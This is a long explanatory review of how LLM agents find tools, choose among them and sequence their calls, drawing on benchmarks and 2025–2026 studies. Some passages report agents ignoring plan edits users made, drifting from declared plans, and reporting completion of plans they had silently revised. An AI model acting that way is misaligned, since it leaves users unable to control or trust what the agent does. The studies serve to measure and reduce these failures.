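A longer list of tools is more likely to contain the right one, but it also gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. Searching the list first to make a shortlist helps only if the search removes wrong tools without losing the right one too often. HumanMCP compares the two approaches with 2,000 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly from the full list 65% of the time. When an embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, first cut the list to ten, accuracy rose to 76%. With BM25, a formula that scores shared words, accuracy fell to 59%, because the right tool was on the shortlist only 61% of the time.

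Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure that corrects for luck. If an agent has N tools, R of them relevant, and the search shows K, then:

```
P_rand  =  1 − choose(N − R, K) / choose(N, K)
BoR     =  log2( P_obs / P_rand )
```

Here choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. P_rand is the chance that a random list includes at least one relevant tool, and P_obs is how often the real search's list does. BoR stands for "bits over random", and each bit is a doubling of the success rate relative to chance. With 58 tools and four relevant ones, a perfect search scores about 1.7 bits when it shows 5 tools, 0.28 when it shows 20, and 0 when it shows all 58.

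The score in the last case is zero because a random list of all 58 tools also contains the right ones. The paper calls this a "collapse" and links it to agents choosing wrong tools, but the score doesn't show that the model will choose badly, and the paper leaves tests with working agents to future research. Its success rule is also too lenient for a request like Dana's. If the agent needs all four relevant tools, showing 20 tools is still highly selective, because a random list of 20 contains all four only 1.1% of the time and a perfect search scores about 6.5 bits.

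*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to train a small program that chooses how many tools to show the agent for each request. In one test with 370 tools, the program's lists averaged about seven tools and contained the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose from the lists, using a version of the program that showed 2.2 tools on average. When the right tool was present, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time from the adaptive lists and 87.1% of the time from a fixed list of five. But the fixed list contained the right tool more often, so Claude chose correctly slightly more often overall with the fixed list (73.3%) than with the adaptive lists (71.7%), a difference of about two requests out of 120.

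The adaptive program's six-point advantage in choosing comes partly from which requests were counted. It often left the right tool off the list when the search had ranked that tool second to fifth, so many of the harder choices were excluded from its score. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, the reported rates work out to about 14 correct choices with five tools and 11 with the adaptive lists. Listing five tools is therefore a reasonable default when a request needs only one, but a request that needs six requires a longer list or another search.

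### Picking one tool from the list

Once the candidate tools are in the context window, the model chooses among them based on their definitions alone, usually with no record of how reliable each tool has been. The wording of a definition also determines whether a search finds the tool. Anthropic contrasts a tool called `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists the filters it accepts and the details it returns, with one called `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query". A search for shipping details could easily miss the second.

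Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested what happens when the candidates are equally good. They made ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each of seven models saw every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. They measured bias as the distance from an even split among the K tools:

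```
δ  =  ½ · Σ | P(i) − 1/K |
```

P(i) is the share of choices that went to tool i. If a model picks one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, δ is 0.4, so 40% of its choices would have to move to other tools to make the split even. The researchers calculated δ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

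How closely a tool's description matched the request was the strongest predictor of whether the tool was chosen. Further training a small model on text full of one service's details also made it favor that service more. Blankenstein and colleagues greatly reduced the bias toward particular tools by first filtering the list to suitable ones and then picking one at random.

Bias between interchangeable tools mainly harms the providers that lose business. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found cases that would also harm the user. In its experiments, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had to call one of two tools. Adding four kinds of empty praise to a description, such as calling the tool "world-class", raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification did no better than a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, the models chose the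 first about 86% of the time.

Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the required language or region, however strongly its listing praised it. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a task with a 300 MB file, where nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB over one limited to 2 GB in 80% of trials with praise and in half of them without it.

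Wang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis before he collected the data, but he calls the results provisional until people have rated the praise phrases. He split numerical limits from other limits later, so that comparison was not preregistered. Both models in the study are small. In an earlier exploratory study, all five models favoured sales language. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the second position in the list and chose the first only 21% of the time. A harness that always puts the best match first would therefore help some models and hinder others.

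The most promising remedies change what the model reads. When Wang moved limits out of prose into labelled fields and removed the praise, nano chose correctly on numerical limits 88% of the time, up from 49%. Removing the praise probably accounted for most of the improvement, since nano scored 84% on plain prose without it. A "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of sales language by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, while a general warning in the standing instructions noticeably changed only Claude's choices.

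### Filling in the arguments

After the model picks a tool, it has to supply the inputs. The tools in TheMCPCompany take 5.5 arguments on average, and some Azure calls require up to 39. About a fifth of the tools have at least one argument that is itself a list or a structured object. To create a virtual machine, the agent has to describe the machine's disk, network and operating system, and must already have created several of these.

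A tool definition specifies which arguments are valid but often leaves out local conventions. Anthropic gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets. Its definition lists the due date as text but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". It also leaves out when to fill in the reporter's contact details and how urgent a ticket must be before it is escalated to a manager, so a call could pass a format check whichever choices the model makes.

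Developers can add example calls to the definition. Three example tickets could show the model that dates follow one format and that only critical bugs need full contact details. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in its internal tests, but it didn't publish the test set. The examples take up more of the context window, and Anthropic's guide says they don't work with its tool search, so developers with a large catalogue of complicated tools have to choose between the two.

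Examples also can't supply a fact that is missing from the request. If Dana says "move the review to Friday" and has two reviews this week, the agent has to look for more context, ask her or guess.

### Who sets the choice

The model makes the final selection from options that other people have already narrowed. Dana's employer decides which services to connect, and the survey of production systems reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically cap a session at 128 to 512 tools. When the catalogue is larger, the agent searches it, and whoever configures the search decides which tools are easy to find. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026), from the agent-software company Arcade, points out that an agent that searches can use only the tools the search returns. Providers write the tool descriptions, and may write them to win business. The harness orders the listings, and that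 order can decide the choice between two similar ones.

Dana is unlikely to notice any of this from the result. Anthropic's tool search does return the model's query and the names of the tools it found, so a harness could show her that the agent searched for "purchase order" and got four matches. She still wouldn't learn about a better tool that the search missed.

Dana has more control if she names the tool herself. The survey describes chat applications and coding assistants that let people select a tool with a button, an @mention or a slash command. Some interfaces also remember a person's choices and highlight the tools they use often. The survey criticizes the many systems that still make the model reason about which tool to use when the user already knows, and recommends letting the user trigger it directly. Naming the tool settles which calendar or mail service handles Dana's request,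 but the agent may still fill in the arguments, so she would have to see the call to know which meeting it is about to move.

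## How an agent decides the order of its tool calls

Once an agent has found the right tools, it must decide the sequence in which to call them. When the agent uses its six tools to reorder Dana's cardboard boxes, it must get the supplier's ID before it creates a purchase order, because the purchase order requires that ID. It can check the stock before or after it finds the last order. Dana would want it to check the stock before it buys anything, although the tool definitions don't require that.

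An agent can choose each call after seeing the previous result, write down all the calls before running any, try several sequences until one works, or write a program that makes the calls. The method affects cost, speed, accuracy and what Dana can see before and during the run.

### One step at a time

Deciding one step at a time is the common default. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a model to alternate between written thoughts and actions:

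```
history = instructions + tool definitions + request
repeat:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is "finish":  return its answer
    result  = run(action)
    history = history + thought + action + result
```

A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the history, where the model can use it to split up the request, note a fact or change course. Because the model picks each call after reading the last result, the agent can drop the purchase as soon as it finds that the warehouse has plenty of boxes. Dana can't review the order of the calls in advance because the model hasn't chosen it yet, but a harness can let her step in before any call.

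Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The agent could search for a page, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer. It got 27.4% of the questions right, compared with 25.7% when the model acted without written thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned without tools. Tools didn't raise accuracy in this test, but they changed the kinds of errors. In samples of 50 wrong answers from each method, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's.

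ReAct's typical failure is to get stuck in a loop, writing the same thought and action again. Reasoning errors, which include these loops, made up 47% of its failures. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

Agents that decide step by step can also stop too early. Kim, Moon and colleagues tested this in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) using WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy an item that fits an instruction. The ReAct agent tended to choose an item before looking at enough of them, and succeeded on 19.8% of the tasks. With the same GPT-3.5 model, an agent that opened all ten or so search results before choosing succeeded on 48.2%.

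*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on household tasks mainly to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. This criticism probably applies less to current models that learned to call tools through reinforcement learning, but it is still worth checking which examples a test supplied.

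### Writing the whole sequence first

An agent can also write every call before it runs the first. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, divided the work between a planner, a worker that runs the tools, and a solver that writes the answer:

```
plan = model(request, tool definitions)
for each step in plan:
    E[step] = run(step.tool, step.input with earlier results filled in)
return model(request, plan, E)
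```

The planner can't know the results yet, so it writes placeholders for them. In simplified form, a plan for Dana's boxes could look like this:

```
E1 = check_stock(item="cardboard boxes")
E2 = find_last_order(item="cardboard boxes")
E3 = get_supplier(id=E2.supplier_id)
E4 = create_order(supplier=E3, quantity=E2.quantity)
E5 = add_event(date=E4.delivery_date)
E6 = send_email(to="warehouse", body="Boxes arrive on " + E4.delivery_date)
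```

A harness could show Dana this plan before running any of it. In ReWOO, code runs the steps, so the agent can't depart from the plan, as an agent that decides again at every step might. But the agent will order more boxes even if `check_stock` returns 4,000, because no later step uses that result (E1).

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and answered 42.4% correctly, while ReAct used 9,795 tokens and answered 40.8% correctly. Over six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and scored 4.4 points higher.

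ReWOO's higher accuracy was unexpected, since people usually act better when they can see what has happened so far. Xu and colleagues read 100 failures from each method to find out why. The reasoning had gone wrong in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. When one tool failed, ReAct often tried another, then returned to the first when that failed too. In 18 cases, it continued until it reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. Context windows are now far larger, so a short task like this would rarely reach the limit, but newer models still get into such loops.

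ReWOO typically fails when its plan rests on a wrong guess about what a tool will return. For example, some plans fetched a person's Wikipedia page and then extracted their age, which failed when the page didn't give it. Planning ahead also works badly in unfamiliar surroundings. In the text game ALFWorld, an agent may have to put a vase in a safe without knowing which of many shelves, drawers and cabinets holds a vase. A planner would have to list a search of every one, while a step-by-step agent can stop looking once it finds a vase.

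Xu and colleagues also forced every tool to return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero, while ReWOO still answered about 13% of the questions correctly. Those correct answers presumably came from the model's training. Xu and colleagues count this as robustness, but a person who asked for sourced facts might prefer an agent that reported the failure.

Because the planner never reads tool results, a developer can train a separate model to plan. Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 plans from GPT-3.5. When used as the planner, it matched GPT-3.5, which is 25 times larger, on three benchmarks.

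### Running independent calls in parallel

ReWOO's plan is a list, but some of its steps don't depend on each other. Kim and colleagues built LLMCompiler to run such steps at the same time. A planner writes the calls, with placeholders for results that aren't available yet. The calls form a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each call to any call that uses its result. A scheduler, which needs no language model, starts each call when its inputs are ready.

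```
graph = model(request, tool definitions, examples)
until every call in graph has finished:
    start each waiting call whose inputs have arrived
    pass each new result to the calls that use it
return model(request, results)        # or ask for a new graph
```

In Dana's plan, the first two calls can start together, and so can the last two. The longest chain has four calls (last order, supplier, purchase order, email), so all six calls take about as long as four made one after another.

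The gains depend on how much of a task can run in parallel. In one benchmark, an agent must choose which of four films is most like another set of four, which takes eight independent searches. LLMCompiler cut the average time from 20.5 to 5.5 seconds and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. On 113 questions that mix searches with arithmetic, it took 16.7 seconds, compared with ReAct's 35.9, at almost the same accuracy. The estimated cost of a thousand questions fell from $480 to $103.

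OpenAI had just introduced parallel tool calls, which let a model request several independent calls in one response. On the same 113 questions, this method took 19.3 seconds and cost $260 per thousand questions. It cost more than LLMCompiler because the model has to read the results and write again after each layer of the graph, while LLMCompiler's planner writes all the layers at once.

The scheduler can run calls in the wrong order when a dependency is missing from the graph. Placeholders record only which call needs another's data, and Dana's purchase order needs no data from the stock check, so the scheduler could place the order before the stock count arrives. To prevent this, the planner has to stop after the stock check and wait for a new plan. Kim and colleagues found few planning errors on their mixed questions, but those questions only require passing facts and numbers from one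 tool to the next. They don't test cases where a person's wishes, rather than data, determine which call must come first.

### What the order costs in tokens

Resending the history makes a step-by-step agent's input grow quadratically, and planning first avoids most of this. If the instructions, definitions and request again take F tokens, and the task produces n results of r tokens each, the model reads

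```
step by step:   (n + 1)·F  +  r·n(n + 1)/2
plan first:           2·F  +  r·n
```

With F = 5,000, r = 1,000 and n = 20, the step-by-step agent makes 21 requests, one for each tool call and one for the final answer, and reads 105,000 + 210,000 = 315,000 input tokens. The planner reads 5,000 tokens, and the final request contains another 5,000 plus 20,000 tokens of results, for a total of 30,000.

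This calculation leaves out everything the model writes, including the plan. It assumes that each response contains one call, that nothing fails, that the harness never shortens the history and that the agent can make a good plan without seeing any results. If the agent has to make a new plan after the tenth result, the extra request adds 15,000 tokens.

Prompt caching, which discounts text stored from an earlier request, narrows the difference in price. Of the 315,000 tokens, 25,000 are new and 290,000 are repeats. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that a repeated token costs a tenth as much as a new one and that every request starts with the same 5,000 tokens.

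| Order of calls | Requests to the model | Input tokens | Equivalent in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, one call per response | 21 | 315,000 | 54,000 |
| Step by step, all 20 calls in one response | 2 | 30,000 | 25,500 |
| Plan first | 2 | 30,000 | 25,500 |
| Plan first, new plan after the tenth result | 3 | 45,000 | 27,000 |

Without caching, planning first costs less than a tenth as much as working step by step, and with caching it costs about half as much. Caching doesn't change the number of requests, so the step-by-step agent still waits for the model 21 times. It also doesn't change the size of the last request, which is 25,000 tokens in every row.

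The discount applies only while the start of the input stays the same. A harness that changes the tool definitions partway through a task loses much of the discount. Anthropic's tool search avoids this by adding newly found definitions after the stored text, so the instructions and core tools at the start don't change.

The second row shows that much of the saving comes from requesting calls in batches. If Dana wants 20 independent quotes, a step-by-step agent that requests them all at once reads no more than a planner does. Planning ahead saves more when each call depends on the one before, because a step-by-step agent has to return to the model after every call.

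### When planning ahead matches step-by-step accuracy

The early comparisons used models from 2023, and some gave the planning agent no way to recover from a failed call. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and a planning agent that makes a new plan when a call fails. They gave both agents the same tools, instructions and worked examples, and ran every question three times. An agent could make up to 30 tool calls and retry failed ones up to eight times.

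Otani and colleagues used about 3,000 questions. Roughly two thirds came from four datasets of questions meant to be answered by querying a knowledge base, a structured store of facts such as Wikidata. The rest came from HotpotQA, and many of these combined several questions into one. The table shows six of the 20 combinations of dataset and model.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, plan first | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, plan first | Input tokens, step by step |
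|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (knowledge base) | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4% | 80.6% | 43,719 | 119,431 |
| KQA Pro | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA (knowledge base) | Qwen3-235B | 72.2% | 74.0% | 16,143 | 25,849 |
| GraphQ (knowledge base) | Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% | 29,062 | 51,442 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

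In 15 of the 20 combinations, the two accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. Otani and colleagues summarise the saving from planning ahead as two to three times fewer tokens, though for input tokens it ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times. The saving was largest on KQA Pro, where the agent had 27 tools with long definitions, and smaller on HotpotQA, where it had two. Caching makes repeated definitions cheaper, so the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens. Planning ahead reduced output tokens only for GPT-5-mini and increased them for the other three models, but output was a small part of the total.

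Three of the five larger differences came from Gemini 3 Flash, which did better with a plan on three of the knowledge-base datasets, by up to 17 points. The other two were on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 did better step by step, by 3 and 10 points respectively.

Gemini's losses came with the repetition that Yao and colleagues had seen in 2022. On GraphQ, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice in 35.8% of questions when it worked step by step, and in none when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write the whole remaining plan pushes the model to change its approach after a failure. But repetition alone doesn't explain the accuracy gap. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of HotpotQA questions when it worked step by step and 6.3% when it planned ahead, yet its accuracy was almost the same both ways.

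They also checked whether step-by-step agents handle complicated tasks better. They measured each task's depth (its longest chain of dependent calls) and breadth (its total number of calls divided by its depth). Dana's six calls have a depth of 4 and a breadth of 1.5. Greater depth hurt planning and step-by-step agents about equally. For GPT-5-mini on KQA Pro, each one-standard-deviation increase in depth multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61 with a plan and 0.64 step by step, and the difference was not statistically significant. Making the tools less forgiving of imprecise inputs also gave the step-by-step agents no consistent advantage.

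These results hold for well-defined questions over stable data. The tools only read, so calling them in a bad order wastes tokens but does no other harm. Failed calls are also easy to detect, because the tool returns an error or no valid result, and the agent writes a new plan only when that happens. A report that the warehouse is full is a valid result, so this agent would still buy Dana's boxes. To prevent that, she would need a trigger based on what the results mean, and the model would then have to read more of them.

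The worked examples may also have helped. Each prompt contained ten examples chosen for their similarity to the question, and according to the 2024 criticism of ReAct, such similarity was the source of ReAct's success. A company whose requests vary widely might get worse plans.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite the study in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, as a challenge to using step-by-step agents by default. They argue that planning first suits predictable environments and that agents should check results more often as uncertainty grows, but they say nobody has tested this directly. Both step-by-step wins in Otani's comparison came on HotpotQA, where search results are harder to predict than database fields. That fits the argument, but the other two models showed no such advantage.

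### Searching over alternative sequences

If an agent can't tell which sequence will work, it can try several. This is easiest when the attempts have no side effects. In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers, such as 2, 4, 4 and 7. A method called Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several first moves, judge which look promising and continue only from those. Here, subtracting 4 from 7 is a good first move because it leaves 2, 3 and 4, which multiply to 24. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 74% of games with this method and took 241 seconds a game. Running the proposals and judgements in parallel cut the time to 84 seconds and left the success rate about the same.

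The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps, so three plausible tools at each of ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. LATS, which applies a tree-search method from game-playing programs to tool calls, explores only some of these sequences but is still slow. On WebShop, it tried up to 30 sequences before buying and took about 1,066 seconds per task, with a reported success rate of 38%. The agent that opened all the search results in parallel took about 11 seconds and succeeded on 44% of the 50 tasks in that comparison.

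Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, try to search only where the model seems unsure:

```
for each step in the given plan:
    sample 10 tool calls from the model
    run the most common one; record the entropy of the 10
while the final result fails the check and attempts remain:
    return to the untried step with the highest entropy
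    substitute another of its sampled calls
    run the later steps again with the new result
```

Entropy measures how widely the choices are spread. If p(i) is the share of samples that chose option i, then

```
H  =  − Σ p(i) · ln p(i)
```

Ten identical choices at a step give an entropy of H = 0. A split of nine to one gives about 0.33, and a split of five, three and two gives about 1.03. The agent would return first to the step with the three-way split because its entropy is highest.

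Wei and colleagues tested the method on SLATE, a simulated online-retail setting with 1,000 tools. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. Reflexion, one of the methods compared, has the model write advice to itself after a failed attempt and then try again.

| Method | Tasks with the correct final result | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.3% | 195 s |
| LATS | 36.5% | 620 s |
| Reflexion | 44.7% | 766 s |
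| Entropy-guided branching | 54.0% | 718 s |

ReAct had one attempt per task and the other methods had several, so LATS and Reflexion are fairer comparisons. Wei and colleagues limited LATS to 25 nodes in its search tree to match the average computation their own method used. On another benchmark with shorter tasks, they let LATS search further, and it matched one version of their method but used many more tokens.

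Branching takes less compute than a full tree search, but with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it still used 2.19 million input tokens per task, about eleven times as many as ReAct. Developers who can see the model's internal probabilities can calculate entropy from them instead of taking ten samples. That version used about 650,000 tokens and succeeded on 67.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for the sampling version.

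Under ReAct, Qwen chose the expected tool about 30% of the time and Claude about 66%, yet both completed 29.3% of the tasks correctly, which makes Qwen's results hard to interpret. Some tools in SLATE can replace others, but the equal completion rates still suggest that the final check misses much of what an agent does during a task.

Uncertainty is also only a partial guide to mistakes. In the version that uses internal probabilities, the share of steps with an unexpected tool rose from 51% in the lowest of five entropy ranges to over 90% in the two highest. But the lowest range contained so many steps that it still had 184 of the 349 errors. An agent that revisits its most uncertain choices first may run out of attempts before it reaches a mistake it was confident about.

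A bigger obstacle to using the method for Dana is that the agent branches only after comparing its final result with a reference answer. SLATE supplies this answer, but a real task usually doesn't. A coding agent can sometimes use a set of tests instead, but nothing comparable exists for a box order. SLATE also gives the agent a fixed plan, so the method searches over which tool to use at each step but doesn't change the order of the steps.

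Searching also requires the agent to undo its earlier attempts. SLATE can replay a task from any step because its tools are simulated. Wei and colleagues note that real systems can sometimes do this with checkpoints and rollback, and they warn against aggressive exploration where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, an agent that emails a warehouse three different delivery dates can't undo those emails. Search is therefore safest when the agent uses read-only tools or a copy of the real system, and Dana sees the chosen sequence before the agent runs it for real.

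### Writing a program that calls the tools

A program can contain loops and conditions, so it doesn't have to return to the model to handle results the model has anticipated. For example, it could order Dana's boxes only if the stock is below 200. Anthropic calls this programmatic tool calling and gives the example of finding which team members went over their travel budget in the third quarter.

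The agent has three tools, which list a department's members, return one person's expenses and return the budget for a job level. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 expense lines. A step-by-step agent would make 20 expense calls, put over 2,000 lines into the context window and leave the model to add them up. With programmatic calling, the model writes a script instead. In shortened form:

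```
team    = get_team_members("engineering")
budgets = get_budget_by_level(level), for each level in team
in parallel, for each person in team:
    total = sum of all amounts in get_expenses(person, "Q3")
    if total > budgets[person.level].travel_limit:
        add person, total and limit to exceeded
print exceeded
```

The script runs in a sandbox. At each tool call, it pauses while the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result to the script. The model receives only what the script prints, which here is a list of two or three people. Anthropic says this reduces 200 KB of expense data to 1 KB of results. In the earlier token calculation, a script that printed 1,000 tokens would reduce the input from 30,000 tokens to about 11,000, not counting the script itself.

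Anthropic didn't measure the savings on this example. On what it calls complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. That is much less than the example suggests, probably because a research agent has to read many of its results to decide what to do next. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that is printed as "GIA" in the post, and from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information. Anthropic reported these figures for its own product in November 2025, without sample sizes or margins of error.

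Anthropic argues that code makes fewer mistakes than a model handling many results in ordinary language. That is convincing for adding up 2,000 amounts, but programs typically fail when they rely on a wrong assumption that doesn't cause an error. The travel script adds up every expense that the tool returns and compares the total with the travel limit. If the tool returns all kinds of expenses and somebody also claimed for a monitor that quarter, the script would count the monitor as travel. A model reading the individual expenses might notice this, but the script puts only a name, a total and a limit into the conversation, so nobody sees the monitor there.

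The script makes the agent's work harder to follow, mainly because the intermediate results no longer pass through the conversation. Dana can read the script if she knows Python, and it shows the order of the calls more exactly than a plan in ordinary language. But if she asks which expense put a colleague over the limit, the model can't answer from its context and has to fetch the expenses again.

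The developer's software still handles the intermediate results, because each tool request goes through it, with a field showing that a script made the request. A harness can log the request and its result, or hold the request for approval, though Dana would probably start clicking through the prompts after 20 nearly identical ones. Saving the conversation no longer captures the intermediate results, so developers have to record them separately.

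Developers also decide which tools a script may call, since Anthropic requires them to enable each one for this use. They could enable the tools that read stock levels and expenses, but not the ones that place orders or send email. The model would then have to make any purchase as a separate call, which Dana would see in the conversation.

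## Plans that people can read and edit, and whether agents follow them

A written plan lets Dana change the sequence of steps before any of them runs. She can delete a purchase, name a supplier or add a check the agent left out. Her changes matter only if the agent follows the plan, and studies from 2026 found that agents often don't.

### Plan modes and joint planning

Many coding agents have a plan mode. The agent can read a project's files and propose steps, but the harness blocks edits until the user accepts the plan. Products differ in how the user can respond. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts GitHub Copilot Workspace, where users could edit the plan directly, with OpenAI's Deep Research, which asks clarifying questions.

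Magentic-UI itself is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. It plans with the user in four stages:

1. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question about it.
2. The agent writes a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the component that will carry it out, such as the web browser.
3. The user edits the steps, comments on them or asks for a new plan. The agent updates the plan and shows it again.
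4. The user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", and only then does the agent start.

During the run, the screen groups the agent's actions by plan step. The user can pause the agent, change later steps or take over the browser.

When the user and agent plan together, the user can supply knowledge that the agent lacks. In one of the paper's examples, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The user can fix this with one edit before the run. The plan is in ordinary language because many users would struggle to read a program, although a program could express more.

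The steps can be very broad. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps. In one example, the first step is to find the latest papers on a subject and the second is to put their details in a file. A user who accepts that plan still lets the agent decide which papers to include.

### What happened when people edited plans

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing the user. On its own, the system correctly answered 30.3% of 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. With hints from a simulated user that had a written solution to each question, it answered 51.9%. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agent got stuck and supply an answer when the agent had none. It supplied the answer to 18% of the questions, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained,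 so it is unknown how much the planning helped.

Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour each, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven edited plans before the run, usually to add personal preferences. Four said that the agent followed its plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't used their changes. One of them said the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Five found the plans wordy or thought that a single step combined several ideas. These remarks come from interviews and from people thinking aloud, so they don't show how often an edit fails.

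### Whether an agent keeps to its own plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured this directly. They had models choose among four planning patterns:

- Predefined: write every step, then follow the steps without changing them.
- Sequential: carry out one step, then revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- Hierarchical: split the task into subgoals and give each to a separate worker.
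- Search: write several plans, run them all and let a model judge pick the best run.

Oota and colleagues tested three models on household tasks in ALFWorld, web tasks in WebArena and Mind2Web, and software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and an ordinary ReAct loop received it as text in the context window. In another, code passed the task to an executor, a program built for the chosen pattern, so the plan determined which step came next. A third condition had no plan.

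For the ordinary loop, a rule-based checker tested whether the agent's actions included every step of the plan in order, allowing other actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that followed the whole plan, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
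| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Some decline in plan-following is expected as plans get longer, because errors compound. An agent that followed each step with a probability of 0.85 would follow 44% of five-step plans in full, 32% of seven-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper, either because agents drift from the plan as the run goes on or because they use up their allowed actions.

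The percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs, the checker's agreement with two human raters was low, with kappa scores of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so people also find it hard to say whether an agent kept to its plan.

An executor built for the pattern keeps the steps in order by design. The next table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the task under each arrangement.

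| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in an ordinary loop | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |

The paper's headline gain on ALFWorld is from 48% with the ordinary loop to 92% with Search, which gets several attempts at each task. When Oota and colleagues gave a loop without a plan three attempts and the same judge, Search still scored 12 to 38 points higher, depending on the model. The hierarchical result of 84% is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on picking the best of several runs.

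Following a plan strictly can also hurt performance. On WebArena, the predefined executor, which never changes its plan, did ten points worse than the ordinary loop, which could depart from its plan. On Mind2Web, no executor beat working without a plan for this model, although Gemma-4-26B rose from 4.3% with a plan in the ordinary loop to 14.7% with the predefined executor. The best executors had a modest advantage on short tasks, and it grew with the number of actions a task needed, most clearly on ALFWorld and WebArena.

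On ALFWorld, the hierarchical executor completed every planned unit in only 30% to 41% of tasks. The sequential executor finished all of its plans, but it can rewrite the remaining steps as it goes. If Dana approves a plan and the agent revises it halfway through, a report that the agent completed its plan may refer to a version she never saw.

### Removing, reordering and repeating a plan

Some coding agents get their plan from a developer. The standing instructions of SWE-agent tell the model to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, varied this plan over 21,120 runs with four models. The agent didn't write the plan and no user approved it, so the study tests obedience to a supplied plan. Its compliance score combines three measures:

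```
coverage  =  planned phases that occur / all planned phases
order     =  most phases whose first occurrences follow the plan / all planned phases
fidelity  =  planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned kinds of phase that occur)
score     =  (coverage · order · fidelity)^(1/3)
```

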